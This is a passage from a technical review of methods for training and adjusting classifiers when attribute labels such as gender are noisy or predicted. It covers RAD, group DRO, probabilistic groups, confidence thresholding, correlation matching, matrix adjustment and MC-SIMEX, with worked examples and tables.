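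Noise had almost no effect on Waterbirds, as the theorem predicts, because the retraining data were already balanced between backgrounds for each type of bird. CivilComments also had little imbalance in the attribute, and balancing only the target, without attribute labels, gave 81.5% on that dataset, nearly the same as RAD.

The abstract states that RAD outperforms methods that use attribute labels "even with only 5% noise" on several datasets. At 5% noise, RAD beat both upweighting and downsampling only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it already led with clean labels. It overtook both at 10% noise on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on CMNIST. Some of these margins are tiny. At 5% noise on CelebA, downsampling led RAD by half a point, or about one of the 180 blond men in the test set.

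When the labels are correct, RAD, which ignores them, scored lower than the better of the two balancing methods, by 1.7 points on CMNIST, 2.6 on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI. Stromberg and colleagues describe the loss as minor, but their MultiNLI figure for label-free methods is the 72.2% that other researchers reported for SELF, a rival to RAD. They could not reproduce that figure, and their own implementation of SELF scored 64.0%.

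The journal version is titled *For robust worst-group accuracy, ignore group annotations*. Ignoring them is sound advice when error rates are above about 10% in strongly imbalanced data. When error rates were below 5%, the labels were usually still worth using. The most popular tool for guessing gender from names has an overall error rate close to that threshold, but its errors are much more concentrated in some groups than random label flips would be.

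### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about noisy labels in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They tested four methods on images and text, including two that reweight the data. Resampling draws training batches evenly from the combinations of target and attribute, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to whichever combination has the highest loss. For these two methods, they corrupted 1% to 50% of the labels that assign examples to combinations. Performance declined once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but both methods still beat ordinary training.

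The kind of noise may explain part of the difference. The two rare combinations together made up 12.5% of the training data. Alloula and colleagues calculate how far resampling can move the data towards balance, and their figures imply that this share would still rise to about 31% with half of the labels corrupted. This is consistent with noise that leaves the recorded group sizes unchanged, so that few examples from other groups enter the small ones. If they had flipped a binary attribute for a random half of the examples, resampling would have left the share at 12.5%.

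They also found that balancing on groups assigned at random generally did worse than ordinary training. An uninformative record is harmless in Stromberg and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and a simple linear model. The other two methods, which change the model instead of reweighting the data, generally helped less, and with noisy labels they often did worse than ordinary training. One of them, which trains a separate output layer for each value of the attribute, was sensitive to even low levels of noise.

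Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) proposes a version that uses group labels to reduce bias. When 10% to 50% of those labels were corrupted, the resulting classifiers were still much less biased than those from ordinary distillation, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

### Probabilities instead of labels

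Turning a program's predicted probability into a definite label discards information about which guesses are doubtful. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the probabilities. They first train a classifier to predict the attribute from a small labelled sample, then apply it to the training data. If it gives a smoker a 70% chance of being a woman, that person counts 0.7 towards women who smoke and 0.3 towards men who smoke. The loss for each combination is

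Σ qᵢℓᵢ / Σ qᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and qᵢ is the probability that the example belongs to the combination. Training then minimises the largest of these losses, plus an allowance that is greater for small combinations. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO.

Ghosal and Li compared the two versions using the same attribute predictions. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

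| Labelled sample for predicting the attribute | Waterbirds, definite labels | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, definite labels | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

Using probabilities improved results by one to three points. On CelebA, 988 labelled photographs were enough to match the 88.7% that group DRO scored using recorded gender for all 182,637. Each average comes from three runs, with a spread of about a point, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Ghosal and Li did not add errors to the labelled sample, and such errors would bias the probabilities.

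The probabilities depend on a person's features but not on the target, so the original problem can return. Suppose a person's features make either gender equally likely and give no information about smoking. In the data where 96% of women and 4% of men smoke, a smoker with these features is a woman with probability 96%, but the method still assigns half of that person's weight to the men who smoke. If many people are this hard to classify, the small combinations of gender and smoking again contain many people who belong to other combinations.

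*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) proposes a more cautious method for data in which only some examples have group labels. It defines a set of plausible group assignments for the remaining examples and trains against the one that gives the highest loss. If the set contains the true assignment, the true worst-group loss cannot exceed the loss that the method minimises. The set must be wide enough to include the true assignment, but widening it makes training more pessimistic.

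### The labels these methods still need

Methods that train without attribute labels usually still need them for tuning. Stromberg and colleagues reserved half of each validation set, with correct attribute labels, to choose RAD's two penalties and its weighting factor. For CelebA, that half contains nearly 10,000 photographs. They describe tuning without a correctly labeled sample as an open question.

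Alloula and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, a method that upweights the examples a first model gets wrong. When they chose its settings by overall accuracy, it improved on ordinary training only for simple images of digits. When they chose them using validation labels for the relevant combinations, it mostly performed about as well as the methods that used such labels for training. A researcher who can check only a limited number of attribute labels should therefore start with those used for tuning.

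Methods that upweight a first classifier's mistakes also need correct targets. Suppose 10% of the smoking labels are wrong in the data where the rare combinations make up 4% of people. A first classifier that predicts smoking from gender will appear wrong about 13.2% of people. Only 3.6% are correctly labelled members of the rare combinations. The other 9.6% are people from the common combinations with wrong labels, so upweighting these apparent mistakes mostly teaches the final classifier false labels.

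Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) confirmed this weakness in a follow-up, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. They propose replacing each example's target label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, then running RAD. They expect this to work less well for attribute labels, because training a network to predict the target places examples with the same target close together but does not directly encourage grouping by attribute.

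*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) finds that correcting targets using neighbouring examples can become unreliable when the wrong targets are concentrated in the rare combinations, where mislabelled examples may have mislabelled neighbours.

### Confounders nobody has labelled

All of these methods require the researcher to know which attribute is the problem, at least when tuning. *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification* (Landeiro, Tran and Culotta, 2019) removes this requirement. It uses a neural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to search for possible confounders that differ between the training and test data. It then uses adversarial training to make the classifier insensitive to those confounders. In general, in this kind of training, a second model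 tries to predict the confounder from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail.

Landeiro and colleagues report that their method outperforms a leading method for adapting classifiers to new data and is competitive with methods that use known confounders. It needs no attribute labels, so misclassified attributes cannot cause attenuation bias. But it does need texts from the population in which the classifier will be used, and its topic model must capture the right confounder. If the gender mix is the same in both sets of texts and only gender's association with the target has changed, the topics that track gender may look much the same in both, and the search could miss them.

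## Repairing predicted labels by confidence thresholds and correlation matching

A program that guesses people's gender from their tweets produces a probability with each guess, and a researcher can estimate how often the guesses are wrong. In 2017, Landeiro and Culotta proposed two ways to use this information to repair the guessed labels before back-door adjustment. Confidence thresholding discards the people whose predicted gender is uncertain. Correlation matching estimates the true correlation between the attribute and the target, then relabels people until the recorded correlation matches the estimate.

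Both methods use the preliminary classifier introduced earlier, which is trained on a separate set of people whose attribute is known and then supplies z′ for the main training set. That separate set does not need to include the target. Neither method changes the back-door adjustment that follows.

### Discarding uncertain guesses

Thresholding has one setting, a cut-off ε between 0.5 and 1:

1. For each person in the main set, take the more probable value of the attribute as z′ and note its probability.
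2. Keep the person only if that probability is at least ε.
3. Run back-door adjustment on the people who remain.

Landeiro and Culotta expect that discarding low-confidence labels will remove mostly mislabelled people if the preliminary classifier is well calibrated, meaning that labels assigned with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But the classifier picks the more probable of two values, so its confidence is always at least 50%, and if it is calibrated, most of the discarded labels are right. On the Twitter data for city and gender, the best preliminary classifier mislabelled about 22% of people, and a cut-off of 0.9 discarded roughly half of all labels. If the classifier was calibrated, at most 10% of the remaining labels were wrong, so between 57% and 67% of the discarded labels were right.

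The labels that pass the cut-off are still more accurate than the full set. In a test with a true correlation of 0.4, the recorded correlation moved towards the true value as the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.95, but it came close only at high cut-offs. Landeiro and Culotta add that this improvement depends on the errors being symmetric. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out that in credit data, where errors follow residential segregation, even the sign of the bias depends on the cut-off.

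Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, used simulations to measure how much discarding people worsens estimates of the effect of group membership on an outcome. The true effect was 1. Each simulated dataset had 3,000 people, each with a correct probability of group membership.

| Cut-off | People kept | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2,538 | 0.447 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
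| 0.65 | 1,662 | 0.164 | 0.019 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 913 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| 0.85 | 364 | 0.778 | 0.525 | 1.303 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 6.984 | 14.963 | 21.948 |

The best cut-off almost removed the bias, but its error was larger than the 0.048 that Kurbucz obtained by using everyone's probabilities directly. These simulated probabilities were weak evidence of membership, and converting them all to labels at a cut-off of 0.5 kept only a quarter of the true effect. With a more informative classifier, which predicted whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000, labels kept about 92% of the association between income and education. But an ordinary regression on the 2,000 people whose income group was known was more accurate than the labels or the probabilities.

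Kurbucz's analysis also shows a problem that no cut-off can solve. If the probability of membership is a function of variables that the regression already controls for, it carries no information about the effect of membership. This problem applies to Landeiro and Culotta's setting, because their preliminary and main classifiers both use the words in a person's tweets. Kurbucz's remedy is to predict the attribute from something the main model does not use, which for Twitter users could be their names. The result helps explain why more accurate labels from the same words might add so little, but it concerns a flexible regression with plenty of data, so it does not prove that predicted labels are useless in a penalised model trained on a few thousand people.

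### Estimating the true correlation

Correlation matching keeps everyone. It starts from a formula that Landeiro and Culotta took from Francis, Coats and Gibson (1999), who studied how poorly reproducible heart measurements limit the correlations between them. Assuming that the target contains no errors, the estimate of the true correlation is

r̂ = r′ × √(1 + Ve/Vz)

where r′ is the correlation between the target and the guessed attribute, Ve is the variance of the errors and Vz is the variance of the true attribute. Nobody has observed the true attribute in the main data, so the method estimates the two variances as follows:

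1. Run cross-validation on the preliminary set, so that the classifier guesses the attribute only for people it was not trained on. Score each guess 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of these scores is Ve, which equals e(1 − e) if a share e of the guesses is wrong.
2. Compute the variance of z′ in the main set and subtract Ve. The result is Vz.

In the balanced smoking example, the true correlation is 0.80 and 20% of the gender labels are wrong, so the recorded correlation is 0.48. Ve is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the variance of recorded gender is 0.25, so Vz is 0.09. The multiplier is √(1 + 0.16/0.09), or 1.67, and the estimate is 0.48 × 1.67 = 0.80, which equals the true correlation.

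This is surprising, because the formula was designed for classical noise and the true variance of gender is 0.25, not 0.09. It happens because Ve measures how much recorded gender varies among people of the same true gender. Subtracting Ve from the total variance of recorded gender leaves the part that comes from true gender, after the errors have shrunk it. The correction requires the ratio of these two parts.

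One can check the general case by writing Ve and the variance of z′ in terms of sensitivity, specificity and the group's share p. If the preliminary and main sets have the same p and the same error rates, the subtraction gives

Vz = (2Se − 1)(2Sp − 1) × p(1 − p)

With nondifferential errors, the true correlation is r′ multiplied by the standard deviation of z′ and divided by (Se + Sp − 1)√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the estimate by this true value gives

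r̂/r = (Se + Sp − 1) / √((2Se − 1)(2Sp − 1))

The estimator is therefore exact whenever sensitivity equals specificity, regardless of group size. When they differ, it always overcorrects, because the numerator is the arithmetic mean of 2Se − 1 and 2Sp − 1 and the denominator is their geometric mean. The table shows the estimate for a true correlation of 0.80 when sensitivity and specificity average 0.8.

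| Sensitivity | Specificity | Overestimate | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 6% | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 15% | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 29% | 1.03 |

The overcorrection is negligible for an accurate tool. It is only 0.2% if 8% of women and 2% of men are mislabelled. But if a tool misses more than half of a group and is right about most other people, Vz is negative and the formula gives no result. This would happen with the surname tool that recognised only 17% of Black voters.

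Unequal error rates also make the estimate depend on the group's share of the preliminary set. Suppose Se is 0.95, Sp is 0.65, and half of the preliminary set belongs to the group. If the group makes up 20% of the main set, the estimated correlation is about 20% too low. If it makes up 80%, Vz is again negative. Matrix adjustment, the standard correction in epidemiology, avoids these problems by using sensitivity and specificity separately.

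### Choosing whom to relabel

Having estimated the true correlation, Landeiro and Culotta look for the set of labels that maximises

(1/n) Σ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) − |r̂ − r(y, z)|

The first term is the average probability of the chosen labels according to the preliminary classifier. The second is the gap between the estimated correlation and the correlation that the chosen labels produce. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels for n people, so they use a greedy search, which takes one person at a time and never reconsiders a decision:

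1. Give everyone the more probable label.
2. Sort people in descending order of the classifier's confidence in that label.
3. Take the next person on the list. If switching the label would bring the recorded correlation closer to r̂, switch it. Otherwise move on.
4. Stop when the gap no longer shrinks.

If the recorded correlation is too low, the search can switch a smoker from man to woman or a non-smoker from woman to man.

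The sort order contradicts the reason given for it. Landeiro and Culotta write that descending order ensures "that we first flip assignments that are likely to be incorrect", but the labels most likely to be incorrect have the lowest confidence and come first in ascending order. Their reason would hold only if they sorted by the probability of the new label instead of the current one.

Ascending order also scores better under their own objective. In a balanced dataset, each useful switch closes the correlation gap by 2/n. Switching a label that has probability q lowers the average probability by (2q − 1)/n, which is at most 1/n. The gain from closing the gap therefore always exceeds the loss in average probability, and that loss is smallest when the least certain labels are switched first.

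The promised code would show which order they used to switch labels, but their results suggest ascending order of confidence. At a true correlation of 0.8, matching raised the F1 score of the gender labels from 0.77 to 0.90. If the errors were nondifferential and symmetric, switching eligible people's labels at random would have raised it to about 0.85, and switching only wrong labels would have raised it to 0.95. Switching the most confident guesses first should have done worse than switching at random.

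Relabelling can improve accuracy because the target is evidence about the attribute. Suppose the preliminary classifier uses a smoker's tweets to estimate a 30% chance that the smoker is a woman. If women are nine times as likely to smoke as men, and tweets and smoking are independent given gender, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 79%. The preliminary classifier could not use this evidence because it did not have access to the target.

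### A matched correlation with the wrong people relabelled

Many sets of labels produce the same correlation, and some are far less accurate than others. In the balanced smoking example, the records list 130 smokers as men and 130 non-smokers as women. Of these 260 people, 180 have the wrong label. Raising the recorded correlation from 0.48 to 0.80 requires switching the labels of 80 people in each group.

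The table compares three ways of choosing them, using a linear model of smoking with recorded gender and two words. "Bestie" is correlated with gender as before and has no other link to smoking. "Lighter" has a correlation of 0.1 with smoking and none with gender. Among people with the same gender and smoking status, labelling errors are unrelated to either word.

| Labels used for adjustment | Wrong labels | Recorded correlation | Bias left in "bestie" | Weight kept by "lighter" |
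|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 20% | 0.48 | 70% | 100% |
| Only wrong labels switched | 4% | 0.80 | 10% | 86% |
| Eligible people switched at random | 14% | 0.80 | 32% | 54% |
| Correct labels switched first | 20% | 0.80 | 44% | 34% |

Matching the correlation reduces the bias in "bestie" even in the last row, where the labels are no more accurate than before, because it undoes the attenuation that kept the weight of recorded gender too small. But it also reduces the weight of "lighter", a word the classifier ought to use. The search relabels people according to whether they smoke, so recorded gender now contains information about smoking that true gender does not, and the classifier partly relies on it instead of on genuine evidence such as "lighter".

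A classifier's decisions depend on the relative sizes of its weights. In the last row, "bestie" keeps a larger share of its bias than "lighter" keeps of its weight, so the classifier relies more on gender, relative to real evidence, than it did with the original guesses. Random switching helps only slightly, so most of the benefit of correlation matching comes from relabelling the right people.

Relabelling also makes the errors differential, even in the best case. When the search switches only wrong labels, 2% of the women who smoke still have the wrong label, compared with 20% of the women who don't. A researcher who later uses the repaired labels to compare smoking rates, or applies a correction that assumes nondifferential errors, would be using labels already adjusted to match a target correlation with smoking.

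The preliminary classifier's confidence matters most when the association is moderate. Among people eligible for a switch, wrong labels outnumber correct ones only if the true correlation exceeds 1 − 2e, where e is the share of all labels that are wrong. If 20% are wrong, the threshold is 0.6. At that error rate and a true correlation of 0.4, only 37% of eligible people have the wrong label, so switching at random would make the labels less accurate overall. Landeiro and Culotta likewise found that the accuracy of the gender labels improved most when the correlation was high.

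### Results for city and gender

Landeiro and Culotta varied the true correlation between city and gender from −0.8 to 0.8. After matching, the recorded correlation differed from the true one by at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.4 without matching. Thresholding achieved similar accuracy only by removing 60% of 1,500 people.

These figures also show that the gender classifier's errors can't have depended strongly on the city in this dataset. Such a dependence would add a constant to the recorded correlation, which the estimator would then magnify. At an error rate of 23%, the multiplier is about 1.9, so if the estimate is within 0.1 of zero when the true correlation is zero, the constant is at most about 0.05.

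The improvement carried over to the main classifier. Adjustment with the original predicted gender labels scored about the same as plain logistic regression. Thresholding raised F1 by a few points at most. Correlation matching raised it by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and performed about as well as adjustment with the observed gender labels.

They then degraded the preliminary classifier by adding errors to its training labels. Thresholding used a cut-off of 0.75. The next table shows the standard deviation of the main classifier's F1 score across shifts, where smaller means steadier performance. Its second column gives the multiplier that the correlation estimator would apply if the data were balanced and the errors symmetric.

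| F1 of the gender guesses | Multiplier | No repair | Thresholding | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 1.8 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.764 | 1.9 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| 0.702 | 2.5 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.670 | 2.9 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| 0.645 | 3.4 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 8.8 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.519 | 26 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.092 |

With the best gender predictions, correlation matching cut the standard deviation by two thirds. It remained the steadiest method down to an F1 of 0.645; below that, it was less steady than no repair. Thresholding never helped much and did harm once the F1 fell to about 0.70.

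The multiplier explains why matching fails suddenly. With 1,500 people, a recorded correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.026. A multiplier of 1.8 raises this to 0.05, but a multiplier of 8.8 raises it to 0.23. The search then relabels people to match a figure that is largely noise, and the guesses are barely better than chance, so they give little basis for choosing whom to relabel. A researcher can compute the multiplier before training anything, and a value above about 3 or 4 is a reason not to use matching.

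### Results for smoking and gender

The other dataset began with about 3 million tweets containing words related to cigarettes, from January and February 2014. Landeiro and Culotta selected 40,000 whose authors' gender they could infer from a name, and labelled 4,500 by hand according to whether the author smoked. A classifier trained on these 4,500 had an F1 of 0.84, and they applied it to the remaining 35,500. They kept the 5,500 predictions made with at least 95% confidence. After collecting more tweets from each author and balancing the four combinations of smoking and gender, they had 4,084 users.

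This dataset is a harder test and also departs from the method's assumptions. The correlation estimator assumes the target has no errors, but here a classifier produced many of the smoking labels. Keeping only confident predictions reduces the errors but over-represents people whose tweets make their smoking status obvious.

The best F1 score was about 0.75, compared with 0.9 for predicting the city. Correlation matching outperformed every other method when the training correlation exceeded the test correlation by 1 or more. It performed similarly to adjustment with observed gender over most of the range, but its accuracy dropped when the training correlation was more than about 0.75 below the test correlation. With no shift, both forms of adjustment scored about 5 points below the best method. Landeiro and Culotta report nearly identical correlation estimates for the two datasets, so a poor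 estimate does not explain the weaker results. They suggest that both repairs may be more sensitive to errors in the attribute when the main task is harder.

### Error rates from another dataset

Correlation matching assumes that the preliminary classifier is as accurate on the main set as on the preliminary one. Suppose cross-validation gives an error rate of 10%, but the true rate on the main set is 20%. In the smoking example, the estimator would multiply 0.48 by 1.25 to get 0.60, recovering less than half of the lost correlation. If cross-validation gave an error rate of 30%, the estimate would be 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation.

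Such differences are likely when the preliminary set contains only people whose attribute is easy to establish. Someone who states their ethnicity in a profile may also write about it more than others do, so the classifier would look more accurate than it is on everyone else. In Xin and colleagues' insurance data, the accuracy of predicted race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of a ZIP code, so error rates from one set of places would not apply to another. Landeiro and Culotta's experiments do not test whether error rates transfer to people whose attribute is harder to establish, because every user in both datasets had a name that revealed a gender.

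Using probabilities directly does not remove the problem. Under the most damaging error pattern in Kurbucz's simulations, the estimated effect fell by 20% when the probabilities were off by 5 percentage points and by 38% when they were off by 10.

Differential errors do more damage because the estimator can move the correlation in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where errors alone produced a correlation of 0.2 between unrelated variables, the estimator would raise it to 0.33. The search would then relabel people to strengthen an association that does not exist, and seven out of eight people eligible for relabeling would already have the correct label.

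### Later methods

Correlation matching seems to have had no independent test since 2017. In their 2018 article, Landeiro and Culotta repeated the experiment with injected label errors, but they did not retest the two repairs and referred readers to the earlier paper for them. All published results for matching come from logistic regression on lists of which words a person used. Matching changes only the attribute labels, so a researcher could also use it before downsampling or before training a neural network. The recorded groups would then have the right sizes, but anyone relabelled wrongly would still be in the wrong group.

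Related ideas have appeared in work on neural networks. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, combine a cut-off with random labels. They do not cite Landeiro and Culotta, but their method addresses the main weakness of thresholding, the loss of training data. It needs a sample with both the attribute and the target:

1. Train a classifier for the attribute on part of the sample.
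2. On the rest of the sample, find the cut-off that best separates its correct guesses from its wrong ones.
3. In the main data, accept guesses above the cut-off.
4. Give everyone else a random label, drawn from the attribute's distribution among people with the same target in the labelled sample.

The random labels preserve the association between attribute and target but are not meant to identify anyone. Jung and colleagues prove that, under the fairness measure they use, giving people random labels is equivalent to leaving them out of the fairness constraint while still using their data to teach the classifier the target.

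They tested the method on face photographs, with age group as the target and ethnicity as the attribute. When only 10% of the photographs had ethnicity labels, accuracy was 8 points higher than after training on the labelled photographs alone, and the gap between ethnic groups was almost 9 points smaller. The method also did better than accepting every predicted label in most comparisons. But these tests used test sets with equal numbers in each group and measured differences in accuracy between groups, not how performance changes when the association between attribute and target shifts.

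Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, apply fairness constraints only to people whose predicted attribute has low uncertainty. They reason that a classifier can hardly discriminate against people whose attribute it cannot detect. The same reasoning suggests that using a confidence threshold to discard people whose predicted attribute is uncertain is a poor way to reduce confounding. These people's words contain few traces of gender, which makes them useful examples for learning the target.

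A single cut-off can also distort the balance between groups. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) reports that a network becomes confident about common combinations of target and attribute sooner than rare ones, so a fixed cut-off admits mostly people from the common combinations. The method sets a separate cut-off for each combination so that all contribute the same number of examples. This matters most in strongly confounded data, where only the rare combinations show the classifier that the attribute does not always predict the target.

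## Corrections from error rates, validation samples and second measurements

Correlation matching uses one overall error rate and requires choosing which people to relabel. Statisticians and epidemiologists have developed corrections that don't require relabeling anyone. These estimate what the data would look like on average with correct labels, and fit the model to that. Most were built to correct a single coefficient, such as the effect of a drug, and not all of them work for a classifier with thousands of features.

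### Inverting the misclassification matrix

Recorded counts are mixtures of true counts, so one can solve for them if the error rates are known. Epidemiologists call this matrix adjustment. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) adapted it from work by Greenland and Lash and combined it with the back-door formula.

In the balanced smoking example, 20% of the gender labels are wrong and the recorded smoking rates are 74% for women and 26% for men. The records list 370 of the 500 smokers as women and 130 as men. If W and M are the true numbers of women and men among the smokers, then

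0.8W + 0.2M = 370

0.2W + 0.8M = 130

The four coefficients form the misclassification matrix. Inverting it gives the general solution:

true members = [Sp × recorded members − (1 − Sp) × recorded non-members] / (Se + Sp − 1)

So 450 of the smokers are women, because (0.8 × 370 − 0.2 × 130)/0.6 = 450, and the other 50 are men. The same calculation for the non-smokers gives 50 women and 450 men. The recovered smoking rates, 90% for women and 10% for men, match the true rates.

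Matrix adjustment can correct a classifier's predictions as well as coefficients. One inverts the matrix separately for each combination of features and target, then applies back-door adjustment to the recovered counts. In the "bestie" example, where 90% of women and 50% of men smoke, this reduces the word's spurious gap from 14 percentage points to zero.

The correction needs the right error rates. If a researcher believes that 10% of the labels are wrong when the true figure is 20%, the recovered smoking rates in the balanced example are 80% and 20%, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Overstating the error rate is easier to notice. An assumed rate of 30% implies 550 women and −50 men among the 500 smokers. Pearl points out that such impossible counts mean the assumed errors are incompatible with the data. In this example, the data rule out any symmetric error rate above 26%.

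If the errors depend on the target, each value of the target needs its own matrix. In the earlier example, differential errors created a correlation of 0.2 between unrelated variables, and the records listed 300 of the 500 people with y = 1 as women. Correcting with the error rates for y = 1 recovers the true number, 250. Using the overall error rates of 20% instead gives 333 and strengthens the false association.

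### The cost in precision

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which also magnifies random error. The table shows how precisely one can recover the share of women among 500 smokers when the true share is 90% and the error rates are known exactly.

| Wrong labels | Se + Sp − 1 | Standard error of the recovered share | Smokers needed to match 500 with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.3 points | 500 |
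| 10% | 0.8 | 2.1 points | 1,280 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3.3 points | 2,970 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 5.3 points | 7,790 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 11.0 points | 33,800 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 22.3 points | 138,000 |

When Se + Sp equals 1, the matrix has no inverse.

This is much worse with text, because twenty words have over a million possible combinations of presence and absence, so almost every combination matches one person or nobody in a real dataset. Inverting the matrix for a single person recorded as a woman gives 1.33 women and −0.33 men. Such fractions add up to sensible totals over a large group, but they cannot give a smoking rate for one combination of words. For data with many confounders, Pearl suggests addressing the same problem of empty cells by condensing the confounders into one score. That doesn't help a text classifier, which has one confounder and thousands of features.

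A linear model avoids the problem because it needs only covariances. Pearl's correction for linear models, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, is

weight on x = [r(x,y) − r(y,z′) × r(x,z′)/k] / [1 − r(x,z′)²/k]

where k is again the reliability of the record. This is the ordinary regression formula with two divisions by k, which undo the shrinkage in the record's correlations with the target and with the feature. For "bestie", the numerator is 0.5g − (0.6g × 0.3)/0.36 = 0, as it should be. With thousands of words, one divides each word's covariance with recorded gender by Se + Sp − 1, does the same for the target, corrects the variance of gender, and solves the regression as usual. Back-door averaging adds the same constant to every prediction of a linear model, so correct weights are enough to correct the predictions.

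This is only an approximation for logistic regression. It also fails if the words appear to explain more than a share k of the variation in recorded gender. With nondifferential errors, that can't happen in the population, but it happens easily in a sample with more words than people.

### A test with text classifiers

In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) tried matrix adjustment where a text classifier had predicted, and sometimes misclassified, the treatment (the variable whose effect they wanted to estimate). The confounder was recorded correctly, so the study tests the correction but not its effect on residual confounding.

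In the Yelp data, the treatment was whether a review was positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two), and the outcome was whether anyone had flagged it as useful. The confounder was whether the reviewer had received at least two such flags in total. A classifier predicted the treatment from the review's words. The researchers let its error rates vary with each combination of confounder and outcome, and estimated those rates from a small training set with the true ratings. They ran the same test on synthetic data with a vocabulary of 4,334 words, and compared each effect estimate with the one perfect labels would have given.

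The corrected estimates varied enormously. On the synthetic data, using the classifier's labels without correction seemed to work better, probably because the classifier was almost always right, leaving little bias to remove. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute the instability to dividing by small numbers estimated from little data. With a vocabulary of 53,197 words, the correction was still erratic and generally did worse than no correction, although it did better than discarding everyone outside the training set.

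The paper's formula may be another cause of the poor results. Pearl's inversion needs the chance of each record given the truth, but the paper defines its error rates as the chance of each true value given the record. Among the smokers in the balanced example, 10 of the 370 people recorded as women are men, and 90 of the 130 recorded as men are women. Putting those shares into Pearl's formula gives 85 women who smoke instead of 450. Error rates defined this way need no inversion, because adding the women in each recorded group gives 360 + 90 = 450. If the code follows the printed definitions, the poor results are weak evidence against matrix adjustment itself.

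### Adding errors and extrapolating back

Inversion removes errors algebraically. MC-SIMEX, which Küchenhoff and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds more errors, watches how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to the point where there would be none. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate*, describe the procedure, which for a misclassified attribute runs as follows:

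1. Estimate the misclassification matrix.
2. Use it to corrupt the recorded labels again, which gives a dataset with two doses of error.
3. Refit the model, and repeat with other doses, averaging over many random corruptions.
4. Fit a curve to the estimates and read off its value at zero doses.

The next table applies this to the "bestie" example, using unlimited data and a quadratic curve through three points.

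| Doses of error | Wrong labels | Smoking gap between recorded genders | Gap for "bestie" after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 8.6 points | 19.3 points |
| 2 | 32% | 14.4 points | 18.0 points |
| 1 (the actual data) | 20% | 24.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 0, extrapolated | – | 37.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 0, true value | 0% | 40.0 points | 0 points |

Extrapolation recovers the gender gap almost completely but removes only about half of the bias in "bestie". That bias has nearly reached its maximum by the second dose, so the researcher learns little from the extra errors about how steeply it falls below one dose. An exponential curve would recover the gender gap exactly, but the researcher can't tell from the data which curve to use.

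MC-SIMEX is useful for classifiers because it works with any model that can be refitted, including one with thousands of word features, and it can extrapolate predictions as easily as weights. It still needs correct error rates, and its usual form assumes nondifferential errors.

Zhao and Wang calculate the path of the estimates directly instead of simulating it. They designed their version for epidemiologists who divide a badly measured quantity, such as daily fat intake, into categories. In their data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, a single day's food diary misclassifies about 37% of people in the top and bottom fifths of fat intake and over 70% of those in the middle three. They keep extrapolation because direct inversion can magnify sampling error and produce impossible averages. Their method corrects comparisons between categories, but correcting the classifier's other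 weights requires an approximation or extra assumptions.

### When the error rates are uncertain

Often a researcher can say only that the error rates probably lie within some range. Quantitative bias analysis repeats the correction across the range and reports how much the answer changes. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable*, derive a formula for the bias that a misclassified confounder leaves behind. In the notation of the smoking example,

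bias = g × [(φ₁₁ − φ₀₁)ℓ + (φ₁₀ − φ₀₀)(1 − ℓ)]

where g is the difference in smoking rates between true women and true men, and ℓ is the share of people recorded as women. Each φ is a share of true women. Its first subscript shows whether people use the word, and its second whether the records list them as women. Among people recorded as women, 92% of those who use "bestie" and 57% of those who don't are women, a difference of 35 points. The difference is also 35 points among people recorded as men. Multiplying by g = 0.4 gives the 14-point gap found earlier.

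Nab and colleagues derived this version for inverse probability weighting, which gives the same answer as back-door adjustment in this example. Their derivation assumes that the errors are nondifferential and that the confounder's effect is the same with and without the treatment.

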